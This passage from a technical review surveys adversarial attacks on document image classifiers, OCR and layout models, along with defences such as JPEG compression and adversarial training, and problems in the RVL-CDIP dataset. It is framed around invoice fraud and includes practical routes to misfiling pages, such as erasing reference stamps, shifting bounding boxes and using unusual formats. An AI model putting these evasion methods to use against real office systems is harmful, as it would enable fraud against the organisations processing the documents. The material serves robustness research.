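Six of the nine attacks use the network's gradients. They combine three methods with the two usual measures of a budget, L∞ and L2. The one-step method is FGSM in its L∞ form, and in its L2 form it follows the gradient itself, scaled to the length of the budget. The other two, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the momentum iterative method (MIM), each took 20 steps. MIM also keeps a running total of gradients, as the watermark attack does.

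Two more attacks test transfer, using images made with the one-step method and MIM against a substitute network. The ninth, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), suits an attacker who sees only the classifier's scores. It estimates the gradient by trial:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + \delta v_j) - L(x - \delta v_j)}{2\delta}\, v_j$$

Each $v_j$ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for every pixel value, and δ is a small number. The program computes the loss once with the pattern added to the page and once with it subtracted, then compares the two. One pattern gives little information, but the average over many patterns approximates the true gradient. Fronteau and colleagues used 40 trial changes in each of 20 steps, which took about 40 times as long per page as BIM.

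With an L∞ budget of 0.02, or about 5 grey levels, BIM and MIM reduced EfficientNet's accuracy to zero and ResNet's to 0.3–0.6%. With an L2 budget of 2, ResNet still classified 12.6% of the pages correctly under BIM, but that budget is much tighter, at about 1.2 grey levels per pixel value when spread evenly.

SPSA cut EfficientNet's accuracy to 2.5% and ResNet's to 39.7%. The budget for these figures is uncertain because the paper gives 0.10 in its text and 0.02 in its table. The black-box images looked blurry and darker than ordinary documents, so a clerk might notice them.

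The team shrank the pages to 240 by 240 pixels before altering them, whereas a real sender delivers a full-size page and the office's software shrinks it. This difference may not hinder the sender much. Pintore and colleagues cite earlier work on image-scaling attacks, in which a change becomes harmful only after the software has resized the image.

### Three defences and what they cost

The simplest defence averages the red, green and blue values of each pixel. RVL-CDIP pages are already grey, so this doesn't affect accuracy on unaltered pages. Without it, an attack can change the three colours separately and cover a grey page with faint coloured noise.

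The second defence compresses each page as a JPEG file and decompresses it before classification. Many firms already compress their scans, but here compression lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 4.0 percentage points for EfficientNet and 2.9 for ResNet.

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the page. In every pass through the training data, BIM altered each page to mislead the current network, which then learned to give the altered page its correct label. This lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 1.8 points for EfficientNet and 1.7 for ResNet, smaller drops than JPEG compression caused.

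The percentages of pages filed correctly, with an L∞ budget of 0.02 for the gradient attacks, were:

| Network | Defence | No attack | One step | BIM | MIM | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | None | 90.8 | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Grey | 90.8 | 26.2 | 76.9 | 16.8 | – |
| EfficientNetB0 | JPEG | 86.8 | 17.6 | 78.8 | 6.7 | 79.1 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Adversarial training | 89.0 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
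| EfficientNetB0 | All three | 89.3 | 88.1 | 87.9 | 87.9 | – |
| ResNet50 | None | 89.0 | 25.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 39.7 |
| ResNet50 | Grey | 89.0 | 26.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | – |
| ResNet50 | JPEG | 86.1 | 34.2 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 47.9 |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial training | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 85.1 |
| ResNet50 | All three | 87.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | – |

The adversarially trained networks kept 84% to 88% accuracy under attacks that reduced the accuracy of the undefended ones to almost zero. Fronteau and colleagues call their first conclusions reassuring and judge that adversarial training works far better on documents than on photographs.

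### When the stronger attack does worse

Some of the results for EfficientNet are the opposite of what would be expected. With the JPEG defence, it scored 17.6% under the one-step attack but 78.8% under BIM, which takes 20 steps and should do more damage. With the grey defence, the scores were 26.2% and 76.9%.

BIM could in principle have found the altered page that the one-step attack produces, because that page is also within BIM's budget. Its failure to do so shows a weakness in the search, not robustness in the network. A page is robust only if no permitted change makes the network misfile it, so the network's robustness is at most its lowest score under any attack. MIM, with the same budget and number of steps as BIM, cut the score to 6.7% with JPEG and 16.8% with grey.

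This pattern suggests gradient masking, which is apparent robustness that arises because a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker, not because the model errs less. JPEG could easily have this effect. It converts each small block of the image into a set of coefficients and rounds each coefficient *c* to a multiple of some step *q*:

$$c' = q \cdot \operatorname{round}(c/q)$$

If *q* is 10, every coefficient between 45 and 55 becomes 50. A small change within that range has no effect on the decompressed image, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack program has to replace it with an approximation, and Fronteau and colleagues do not say which one they used.

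Unreliable gradients would hurt BIM more than the other two methods. If BIM moves each pixel by a twentieth of the budget in each of 20 steps, and the direction is random each time, most of the moves cancel and a typical pixel ends up only about a fifth of the budget from where it started. The one-step attack always uses the full budget, and MIM's running total averages out some of the errors.

The grey defence's 76.9% accuracy against BIM on EfficientNet is harder to explain. Averaging three colour values has a simple, exact gradient, and BIM cut accuracy to 0.4% on ResNet with the same defence. The cause may lie in EfficientNet or in how the team ran the attack. In either case, the 16.8% accuracy under MIM is better evidence of how well the defence works.

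Fronteau and colleagues noticed the irregularities and call the benefits of both defences inconsistent, but they never mention gradient masking. They conclude that JPEG compression improves robustness. Their figures support a harsher conclusion, because JPEG left both networks below 7% under the most damaging attack.

### Images made for another network

The transfer tests support the same conclusion. The team altered pages to fool an adversarially trained network of one design, then submitted them to networks of the other design. These pages lowered the accuracy of the undefended networks by only 7 to 8 points with a budget of 0.02, but the loss reached 36 points with a budget of 0.10, or about 26 grey levels.

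EfficientNet with JPEG lost about 14 points at the smaller budget, twice as much as without JPEG, and its accuracy fell to between 72% and 73%. The attacks used no information about that network, yet they reduced its accuracy more than BIM did with full access to it. The 78.8% accuracy under BIM therefore probably overstates the network's robustness.

The adversarially trained networks lost at most 1 point at the smaller budget and less than 4 points at the larger one. The substitute networks were trained on the same pages as their targets, an advantage an outsider attacking a bank would rarely have. But an attacker could also combine several substitutes, which the team didn't try.

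### How far to trust the adversarial training

The results for adversarial training pass the checks that JPEG fails. BIM did at least as much damage as the one-step attack, and attacks with full access did more damage than transferred images. It is also plausible that the robustness is real, because a page's type depends partly on large features, such as blocks of text and wide margins, that a change of 5 grey levels can't hide.

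However, the attacks behind these results were not very strong. BIM had already failed badly against EfficientNet with two other defences. It also supplied the training examples, so the network may have learned to resist BIM's particular way of searching. SPSA needs no gradients and could have served as an independent check, but it was too weak to confirm that a network is safe. It left EfficientNet with JPEG at 79.1% accuracy, whereas MIM reduced accuracy to 6.7%.

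A convincing test would run PGD for hundreds of steps from many random starting points, as Mądry and colleagues did on smaller images. It would also replace the usual loss with the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Fronteau and colleagues mention both a loss of this kind and a method for choosing better starting points in their survey of earlier work, but their nine attacks include neither. Testing the combined defence, which includes JPEG, requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Such an attack could compress the page normally when computing the network's output but ignore the compression when computing the gradient.

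A simple check on any such attack is to keep raising the budget. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every page the same uniform grey, so the attack is faulty if accuracy stays above about one in sixteen.

Until someone runs such tests, 84% to 88% is best read as an upper limit. Fronteau and colleagues also don't state the budget they used in training, which makes it hard to judge how far the protection extends.

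### Classifiers that also use the words

Classifiers that combine the image with the OCR text have a second source of evidence, since a faint change that misleads the image network may leave the words readable. But an attacker can also target the text. Fronteau and colleagues leave testing whether their altered pages would fool LayoutLMv2 or DocFormer to future work, and they also suggest research on attacks that cause OCR errors.

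Ordinary differences between OCR programs already affect such classifiers. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) trained and tested the same classifiers on the output of two OCR programs, Amazon's Textract and Tesseract. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 8.3 points lower with Tesseract than with Textract, and LayoutLM, which also uses the positions of the words, scored 4.1 points lower. Those OCR errors were accidental, so an attacker who can choose the errors, as Song and Shmatikov did with newsgroup messages, should be able to do much more damage.

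Attacks can also target word positions. *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (2025) criticises earlier work for not exploring robustness to changes in layout.

### Damaged pages

A network that resists attacks may still fail on a creased or badly lit page, and the reverse is also possible. Saifullah, Siddiqui and colleagues (2022), in *Are Deep Models Robust against Real Distortions?*, measured how image-only classifiers cope with damage that nobody has designed to mislead them. They applied 21 kinds of artificial distortion, each at five levels of severity, to all 40,000 RVL-CDIP test pages. The percentages of pages misfiled, averaged over the five levels, include:

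| Distortion | AlexNet | ResNet50 | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Ink blotches | 23 | 15 | 9 |
| Motion blur | 24 | 20 | 13 |
| Changed contrast | 37 | 38 | 12 |
| Fibrous paper texture | 29 | 52 | 18 |
| Multiscale paper texture | 45 | 72 | 29 |

The figures for ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B4 are approximate because Saifullah and colleagues give them as rounded ratios to the errors of AlexNet, an older network. The 72% figure is doubtful because they report worst accuracies of about 40% in their abstract.

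Fronteau and colleagues did not compare their attacks with random noise, but these results allow a rough comparison. Random noise raised ResNet's error rate from 10% to 16%, while 20 steps of BIM at 5 grey levels raised it to 99.7%. The comparison is rough because each team trained its own copy of the network and the two teams did not match the size of their changes.

EfficientNet handled damaged pages much better than ResNet did, but ResNet often did better under attack. Under SPSA, ResNet's accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 2.5% for EfficientNet. The teams used different sizes of EfficientNet, but a good score on damaged pages clearly doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks.

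### Documents from elsewhere

RVL-CDIP consists of documents from 2006 or earlier that were released through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) collected 1,002 pages that belong to 12 of RVL-CDIP's 16 classes but come from government archives and web searches. Most are recent, and many have never been on paper.

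Larson and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP. The classifiers scored between 87% and 93% on the ordinary test pages and between 56% and 79% on the new ones. ResNet50 fell from 90.0% to 59.8%. The new pages look cleaner than old scans, so the team also added artificial scanner noise. This made little difference to most of the classifiers, but it lowered the score of the best one, DiT, from 78.6% to 70.6%.

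The drop in accuracy on new documents limits how much adversarial training can help an ordinary office. An attacker can always leave a page unaltered, so accuracy under the worst attack can't be higher than accuracy without one. If an adversarially trained ResNet lost as much accuracy on new documents as the ordinary one did, it would file only about 60% of them correctly even without an attack.

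Offices also receive pages that belong to none of the classes. Larson and colleagues collected 3,415 such pages, including court documents, sheet music and schedules. A classifier with 16 classes has to pick one of them, so the office needs a confidence threshold below which a person looks at the page. The usual measure of how well this could work is the AUC, the probability that the classifier is more confident about a randomly chosen page that belongs to a class than about one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

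Using the highest class probability to measure confidence gave an AUC between 0.84 and 0.89 when the pages that belonged came from RVL-CDIP, but only 0.58 to 0.73 when they came from the new documents. The classifiers apparently recognised the look of an old tobacco-company scan more than the type of document. A sender could therefore get a page misfiled by choosing an unusual format, without computing an adversarial perturbation.

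*GVdoc* (Mohbat, Zaki and colleagues, 2023) presents a classifier that ignores the image and uses only the words and their positions. The classifier treats each word as a point in a network and links it to its neighbours on the page and to nearby words in the same paragraph. It scored 87.6% on the RVL-CDIP test pages and 89.9% on the new documents, while the larger LayoutLMv3 fell from 93.1% to 82.4%.

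GVdoc's overall advantage over LayoutLMv3 comes from handwritten pages. These make up 176 of the 1,002 new pages, and GVdoc classified 85.1% of them correctly, compared with 25.7% for LayoutLMv3. The difference is about 105 pages, which is more than the gap between the two models across all 1,002.

GVdoc's results on pages outside the classes are too good to accept without further checks. With the energy score as the measure of confidence, its AUC was 0.997 for the new documents but only 0.955 for the RVL-CDIP test pages, which should be the easier comparison. With the highest class probability, the AUC for the new documents was a more ordinary 0.865. A difference in how the two collections were prepared might explain the near-perfect score, but Mohbat and colleagues do not investigate this possibility.

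### What is wrong with RVL-CDIP

In their audit of the collection, Larson and Leach trace much of the trouble classifiers have with new documents to faulty training labels. Over about two years, seven volunteers checked all 400,000 pages against written definitions of the classes, which the original release lacked. They found faulty labels on 10.5% of the pages. About half of these pages fit none of the 16 classes, and most of the rest belong in a different class. The error rate ranges from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters, many of which are really memos.

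Retraining on corrected labels helped much more on the new documents than on the old test pages. The percentages of pages classified correctly were:

| Classifier | Original test pages | New documents, original training labels | New documents, corrected training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (image) | 90.9 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| DiT (image) | 92.8 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| BERT (text) | 92.3 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
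| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and positions) | 94.8 | 83.7 | 97.2 |

Nearly all of LayoutLMv3's improvement was on handwritten pages. It classified between 16% and 31% of them correctly with the original labels, depending on the training run, and 93% with corrected labels. GVdoc's lead may therefore be due less to its design than to the effect of the faulty labels on LayoutLMv3, though the two teams used different OCR programs.

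The audit also found that about 35.2% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy among the training pages, such as the same form filled in with different details. The detection method misses roughly one pair in six, so the true share is higher. For invoices, the share is at least 69%. On the test pages without a detected duplicate, the classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower. Classifiers never trained on the collection scored about the same on these pages as on the rest, so the drop comes from removing pages that resemble the training data.

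The third fault is a reference number that the companies' lawyers stamped on the pages. About 92% of the pages carry one, and similar documents tend to have similar numbers. A classifier given only information about the stamps, such as their position and digits, picked the right class for 69% of the pages. When Larson and Leach erased the stamps from the test pages, seven image-only classifiers lost 3.1 to 4.8 points, and Donut fell from 95.2% to 84.2%.

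Erasing the stamps was part of an audit, but anyone who erased them to get a page misfiled would be making an adversarial example, without gradients or queries. A reader wouldn't notice that the number was gone. An office's own documents don't carry these stamps, but a classifier trained on those documents could come to rely on a barcode or a received-on stamp in the same way.

### What the faults do to a robustness score

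Suppose RVL-CDIP labels a memo as a letter, and the classifier has learned to repeat the mistake. An attack that changes its prediction to "memo" counts as a success, although the page is now filed correctly. If the classifier instead predicts "memo" from the start, that counts as an error before any attack, and an attack that changes the prediction to "letter" raises the measured accuracy.

Faulty labels are common enough to matter when differences are small. At the audit's error rate, about 105 of the 1,000 pages that Fronteau and colleagues used have faulty labels. Adversarially trained EfficientNet lost only 13 pages to the gradient attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.02, and pages on the border between letters and memos are probably among the easiest to get misclassified. Against BIM, adversarial training alone and all three defences together differ by 0.2 points, or two pages, which is too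 small a gap to be meaningful. The collapse of the undefended networks and the gap between BIM and MIM on EfficientNet with JPEG are both far too large for faulty labels to explain.

Faulty labels may also make classifiers look more fragile than they would be on a clean collection. On the test pages that fit no class, fit several or remained doubtful, erasing the stamps lowered the image-only classifiers' scores by 12 to 18 points, compared with 2 to 4 on the other pages. The classifiers had evidently used the stamps to reproduce labels that the page's content didn't support. An attacker can probably change an answer easily if it depends on one small mark.

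Duplicates have the opposite effect. About a third of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set. Adversarial training teaches the network to classify altered versions of the training pages, so its accuracy under attack may partly reflect training on near-copies of the test pages.

This effect can be bounded. If 352 of the 1,000 pages have a near-copy in the training data, and adversarially trained EfficientNet classified all of them correctly under attack, it must also have classified 525 of the other 648 pages (81%) correctly to reach its total of 877. The same calculation gives 76% for ResNet under BIM. Even on this extreme assumption, the duplicates the audit detected don't explain the result away, and weak attacks remain the greater reason to doubt it.

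Larson and Leach have released the corrected labels and versions of the pages without the stamps, so other researchers could repeat the attacks on cleaner data. They could also attack classifiers that were not trained on RVL-CDIP. SigLIP 2, a general-purpose model that matches images with descriptions, scored 93.1% on the new documents when given only the names of the classes, better than every image-only classifier in the audit trained on RVL-CDIP.

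## Attacks that manipulate page layout

After the council's software has filed a page as an invoice, it still has to identify which number is the amount due. An invoice may list a subtotal, a tax amount, an earlier payment and a total, and the transcript alone often doesn't show which is which. A clerk looks for the number next to "Total". Models like LayoutLM also use position, which they get from the OCR program, so a wrong position can put a number in the wrong field even if every word was transcribed correctly.

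### How the model uses a box

An OCR program reports each word with a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that encloses it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *LayoutLM*, scale every page to a grid from 0 to 1,000 and describe each box by its top left corner (*x*₀, *y*₀) and its bottom right corner (*x*₁, *y*₁). The model looks up each coordinate in a table of learned vectors, *X* for horizontal positions and *Y* for vertical ones. It adds these to a vector *w* for the word and a vector *p* for the word's place in the reading order:

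$$v = w + p + X[x_0] + Y[y_0] + X[x_1] + Y[y_1]$$

LayoutLM can also add features from the part of the image inside the box, so a wrong box supplies the wrong part of the image. LayoutLMv3 instead divides the page image into patches and processes them alongside the words, as *PrIeD-KIE* (2023) describes.

The model then relates every word to every other word and gives each word a label such as "total" or "date". It learns how to pair numbers with headings from its training documents instead of following a fixed rule. For example, it learns that the number for "Passport ID:" is usually to the right of those words or below them.

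### An amount under the wrong heading

Suppose the supplier's invoice has two headings side by side, "Already paid" centred at *x* = 500 and "Amount due" centred at *x* = 600. The figure "1,400.00" is below them in the box (520, 700, 600, 720). The box is centred at *x* = 560, 40 units from "Amount due" and 60 from "Already paid".

If the box slides 20 units to the left, to (500, 700, 580, 720), its centre moves to 540 and the two distances swap. A program that assigned each amount to the nearest heading would record the 1,400 euros as already paid. LayoutLM uses a more complicated, learned weighting, but the shift also moves its evidence towards the wrong heading.

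Researchers measure the size of such a shift by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the old and new boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Each box here is 80 by 20 units, or 1,600 in area, and they share 60 by 20, or 1,200:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1200}{1600 + 1600 - 1200} = 0.6$$

An IoU of 1 means that the box hasn't moved. A limit of 0.6 lets a box move sideways by up to a quarter of its width, or up or down by up to a quarter of its height. This amount could move down by only 5 units, which is not enough to reach the next row. If it had been directly below "Amount due", the permitted sideways shift would also have left it much closer to the correct heading. If a system matches each amount to the nearest heading, an attack within this limit can therefore affect only amounts whose position was already a little ambiguous.

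### Six combinations of changes

In *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) tested six combinations of changes to boxes, pixels and text, mostly with an IoU limit of 0.6. They used scanned forms (FUNSD), two sets of receipts (CORD and SROIE) and questions about documents (DocVQA). Four of the six model families they tested, LayoutLMv2, LayoutLMv3, ERNIE-Layout and GeoLayoutLM, use the page image. The other two, LayTextLLM and Llama 3, receive only words and boxes.

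The random version of the attack moves each box in one of four directions or changes its size slightly. The gradient-guided version can't compute gradients for the coordinates directly, because they are whole numbers that the model looks up in a table. Nguyen Tien and Le therefore trained a small network to convert the model's internal vectors back into boxes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the vectors over ten steps to raise the model's loss, and the network converts the results into new boxes. The program moves any box outside the permitted range back into it and keeps the most damaging of the ten candidates.

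The table shows how many percentage points LayoutLMv3's score fell when the attack moved the boxes of whole lines. For forms and receipts, the score is F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that the model finds.

| What the attack changes | FUNSD, random | FUNSD, PGD | CORD, random | CORD, PGD | SROIE, random | SROIE, PGD | DocVQA, random |
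|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 7.9 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Boxes and pixels | 16.2 | 13.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Boxes and pixels, plus a distortion | 17.8 | 14.4 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Text | 7.3 | – | 7.1 | – | 20.8 | – | 34.5 |
| Boxes and text | 16.6 | 22.8 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 26.1 | 35.8 |
| Boxes, pixels and text | 28.9 | 29.2 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 23.4 | 28.2 | 35.4 |

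In the rows with pixels, the program moves each box together with the part of the image inside it. The text changes replace 10% of the characters at random.

Boxes matter most on forms, where random shifts alone lowered the score by 7.9 points. On receipts, the same shifts did almost no harm, and changing the text did far more. Part of the text effect comes from the scoring method rather than model error. DocVQA's score compares the spelling of the answer with that of the correct one, so a model that finds the right words but copies their altered characters still loses about 10% of its score. The effect would be larger on SROIE if its score required an exact match, as it usually does, because a ten-character value has only a 35% chance of remaining unaltered.

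The stray accents used by Boucher and colleagues lowered LayoutLMv3's score by 16.8 points on FUNSD and 22.4 on CORD, more than random character changes did.

### What the gradient adds

Nguyen Tien and Le state in their abstract that gradient-guided shifts outperform random ones in all the models they tested, but their results don't fully support this. On FUNSD, random shifts did more damage than PGD when the pixels moved with the boxes, with or without the extra distortion. In the test with all three kinds of change, PGD was ahead by only 0.3 points. As with the weak attacks on Fronteau and colleagues' classifiers, the guided search evidently missed the most damaging change, possibly because it chooses the boxes without accounting for how moving the pixels will affect the model.

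PGD's advantage over random shifts is clearest under a tight limit. With an IoU of at least 0.9, random shifts lowered scores on FUNSD by 0.5 points, while PGD lowered them by 6.5. Loosening the limit to 0.75 lets a box move nearly three times as far, but the drop under PGD grew only to 6.6 points.

The network that converts vectors into boxes may explain this. Even without an attack, its reconstructed line boxes on FUNSD overlapped the true ones by only 89% on average, so replacing the true boxes with reconstructed ones might lower the score by itself. On CORD, where the average overlap was 95%, PGD lowered the score by only 0.5 points at the tightest limit. Nguyen Tien and Le don't report a score for reconstructed boxes without an attack, which would separate the effect of reconstruction from that of the attack.

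Bounding boxes computed to attack LayoutLMv3 also lowered other models' scores. On FUNSD, LayoutLMv2 lost 20.2 points when only the boxes changed, but it lost 18.7 when they were shifted at random. With all three kinds of change, it lost 55.5 points, compared with 40.8 when the changes were random. ERNIE-Layout never lost more than 7.5 points. Models that do not use the page image were also fairly resistant to the combined attack, and their largest drop under PGD was 7.9 points, for a small Llama 3 model on SROIE.

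### Moving a line or a word

Moving only the boxes of whole lines lowered LayoutLMv3's score on FUNSD far more than moving only the boxes of single words. Random shifts lowered the score by 7.9 points for lines and 0.3 for words, and PGD lowered it by 13.3 and 1.3. The word results are Nguyen Tien and Le's line results minus the differences they report. Changing only the text lowered the score by about 7 points in both cases, as expected, since that attack doesn't move the boxes.

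An IoU limit favours the line attack because it lets larger boxes move further. At a limit of 0.6, a line 160 millimetres wide can slide sideways by 40 millimetres, but a word 16 millimetres wide can slide by only 4. LayoutLMv3 also gives all the words in a segment, such as a line, the same position, a practice that *LayoutMask* (2023) describes too. One wrong line box therefore misplaces every word in the line.

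An earlier experiment confirms that models tolerate small errors in word boxes. In *Robustness Evaluation of Transformer-based Form Field Extractors via Form Attacks*, Xue, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained LayoutLM to find seven fields, such as the invoice number and the amount due, and tested it on 338 real invoices. They moved each word box at random, typically by about half its width and half its height. A shift of that size in both directions leaves an IoU of 0.14 with the original box, well outside Nguyen Tien and Le's limit. The F1 score with the shifted boxes was 70.3%, compared with 70.0% on the unaltered invoices.

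### Reading order and rearranged forms

Xue and colleagues did much more damage by changing the order of the words or rearranging the form. They call these changes "form attacks", but they used no gradients and mainly wanted to imitate poor OCR and unfamiliar layouts. The F1 scores on the invoices, in per cent, included:

| Change | LayoutLM | BERT (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 57.8 |
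| All words in random order, boxes unchanged | 55.9 | 38.6 |
| Labels such as "Invoice No." missing | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| Label-and-value pairs swapped with one another | 58.8 | 54.4 |

Word order matters because the vector *p* encodes which words follow one another. Using positions on the page makes LayoutLM less dependent on word order than BERT but more dependent on where each field usually appears. Swapping the pairs lowered LayoutLM's score by 11.2 points and BERT's by only 3.4, though LayoutLM still scored higher. Training LayoutLM on words in random order didn't solve the problem, because its score on the ordinary invoices then fell to 58.7%.

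Receipts were even more fragile, because the company name and address always appeared at the top. When Xue and colleagues moved both to the bottom, LayoutLM's score for the address fell to 1.7%. A person could easily read such a receipt, and a sender could make one in any word processor without knowing anything about the model's parameters.

Forcing the wrong reading order is harder for a sender, because the OCR program works out the order itself. Some programs use XY-cut, a rule that divides the page along its white gaps. According to *ROAP* (2026), such rules are sensitive to tilted pages, irregular alignment and multiple columns. A sender could introduce any of these deliberately, but the paper describes them as problems in ordinary documents. The choice of extraction model also matters. In *Reading Order Matters* (2023), shuffling the input words sharply reduced the accuracy of one reading-order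 model, LayoutReader, but left the accuracy of another, which ignores input order, stable.

### Who can move a box

Nguyen Tien and Le, like Xue and colleagues, changed the boxes after the OCR program had produced them. To do the same, an attacker would need access to the data inside the workflow and, for PGD, the parameters of the model or a similar one. Someone with that much access could replace "1,400" with "7,400" in the transcript or the payments database. The one advantage of moving a box is that an auditor who compares the transcript with the page will find every word correct.

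A supplier has less power, because they can choose where to print the amount but the OCR program then draws a new box around it. The test in which boxes and pixels move together comes closest to this, but Nguyen Tien and Le did not run OCR on the altered images, so the test doesn't show which boxes the office's software would have found. Some of these layouts might also mislead the clerk. If she too reads the 1,400 euros as already paid, the page is a misleading invoice, not an adversarial example.

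None of the tests tried to move an amount into a chosen field. A drop in F1 can come from any kind of error, and in the usual FUNSD task the model only labels text as a question, an answer, a header or something else. The results show that wrong boxes cause errors, but they don't measure how often a fraudster could get "Amount due" recorded as "Already paid".

### Layout analysis on damaged pages

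The sender can produce bad boxes from outside only by misleading the layout analyser, the program that finds text blocks, tables and figures on the page. Ordinary damage to a page already causes the analyser to make mistakes. *RoDLA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied 12 kinds of distortion at three levels of severity to about 450,000 page images and introduced an analyser meant to withstand them. *DocLayout-YOLO* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer analyser on the same distortions. The scores below, for pages from scientific articles, are mean average precision in per cent, which rewards finding the right regions with accurate boxes.

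| Distortion | RoDLA | DocLayout-YOLO-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Rotation by up to about 15 degrees | 31.6 | 21.2 |
| Warping | 79.3 | 85.7 |
| Ordinary text watermark | 92.9 | 97.4 |
| Pictures in the background | 61.6 | 96.4 |
| Fibrous paper texture | 0.3 | 95.9 |
| Average of all 12 distortions | 70.0 | 85.8 |

The newer analyser handles paper texture, on which RoDLA failed completely, but does worse on rotated pages. Upright boxes fit tilted text badly, and *RT-DocLayout* (2026) reports that analysers that use them lose noticeably more accuracy on warped and skewed pages. Straightening the scan in software first should remove much of this problem.

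Document parsers that both find the layout and transcribe the text now do well on real distortions. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) consists of 1,355 pages recaptured under five conditions, including warping, skew and uneven light. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives its system an overall score of 95.2 out of 100 on these pages. This score comes from the system's developers, and nobody chose the distortions to mislead the parser.

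### Attacks on the layout analyser

The parsing experiment in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* uses an adversarial watermark to attack MinerU2.5, a parser that finds the regions of a page, sends each one for recognition and assembles the results. The attack changes only the page image. It can't compute gradients through the choice of regions or the assembly, so it targets the layout stage's internal representation of the image. The experiment then runs the whole parser on the altered page.

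In a diagnostic test on 200 pages, the edit distance between the parser's text and the true text (where 0 is a perfect match) was 0.06 on clean pages and slightly lower with a plain watermark. Swapping parts of the attacked and clean runs, to find which stage was failing, gave an edit distance of about 0.84 in two conditions and 0.07 in another, and 37 attacked layouts came out empty. The paper identifies layout and the routing of regions as a major cause of the failures.

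This is much closer to what a supplier could do than editing boxes inside the software, and the plain watermark shows that the mark itself isn't the cause. But the attacker still needs the parser's parameters, and the attack aims to spoil the whole text, which an office would notice more easily than a single amount in the wrong field.

Research on photographs suggests that more selective attacks may be possible. *DPatch* (2018) describes a patch as small as 40 by 40 pixels that makes object detectors such as Faster R-CNN find only the patch. Layout analysers use the same kind of detector, and *RoDLA* includes Faster R-CNN in its comparison. A mark that hid the line "Already paid" from the analyser would be useful to a dishonest supplier, but the *DPatch* attack was on photographs, not documents.

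An office can look for such weaknesses without knowing how its parser works. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026) describes an audit that alters a page, runs the parser again and compares the resulting boxes, region types and text with those from the clean page.

A PDF invoice stores its text separately from its appearance, so the sender can put the words in a different order from the one a reader sees. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) lists this reordering among known attacks on language models that take their text from PDFs. The attack doesn't work on paper invoices, or in an office that turns every PDF into an image and runs OCR on it.

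## What an attacker needs: model access, queries and paper

Nearly all the attacks that made a model output a chosen word required access to the model's parameters. A supplier who writes to the council may not know which OCR program the council runs. If the letter goes by post, the alteration also has to survive printing and scanning. An attacker without the parameters can compute the alteration on a similar model, or query the real one and learn from its confidence scores or output text. Someone with access to the training data can corrupt the model and then needs only a small mark on the page to fool it.

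### Parameters and settings

Anyone can download Tesseract or DeepSeek-OCR and compute gradients through it. Chen and Xu argue that white-box attacks also matter for commercial products, because many of these build on similar open-source models. Song and Shmatikov add that many systems use standard preprocessing, which an attacker can easily reconstruct.

Their own tests on other OCR programs cast some doubt on this, because differences in preprocessing were enough to defeat the attack. For example, an attacker has to know whether the office binarises its scans. The downloaded model doesn't contain that information, so a supplier has to guess, whereas an employee can look it up.

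### Images made for another program

Song and Shmatikov's altered images did not work on GOCR or on the older version of Tesseract. Both recognise one character at a time, so they process the image very differently from the network used to compute the changes.

The images also failed to fool OCRopus, even though its recogniser, like Tesseract 4's, is a recurrent network that reads whole lines. OCRopus binarises the page first, and Song and Shmatikov report that this step destroys almost all of the perturbation. They give no failure rates for any of the three programs.

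Adversarial images made for one OCR model cause errors in another much more easily than they make it output the attacker's chosen words, as Chen and Xu found when they tried their images on Tesseract. They suggest that the noise in the images may disturb features that both models rely on, or that Tesseract can't handle noise. If Tesseract can't handle noise, an attacker could cause errors with ordinary noise, without any computation. Xu and colleagues' trial of Baidu's service left a similar doubt about chosen outputs.

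An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong reading, but a targeted attack needs one particular string, and two models that both misread an image will seldom misread it in the same way. Untargeted transfer is enough for a publisher who wants to stop pirates from copying text with OCR, but not for the employee who wants "now" in place of "not". *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch* (2023) describes a pattern placed behind the text that is meant to prevent such copying. Its designers computed it against CRAFT, a program that finds text in images, and it also impaired most of the other detectors they tried. Two commercial services, Aliyun and Baidu, made many spelling errors on the protected text, and Baidu also reported text in many blank areas.

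### Estimating a gradient from the output text

Confidence scores are the most useful information for an attacker after the model's parameters, because they show whether a change has helped even if the answer stays the same. The attack on cheque-reading software relied on them. However, many OCR services return only text, and most small changes to a page don't alter that text.

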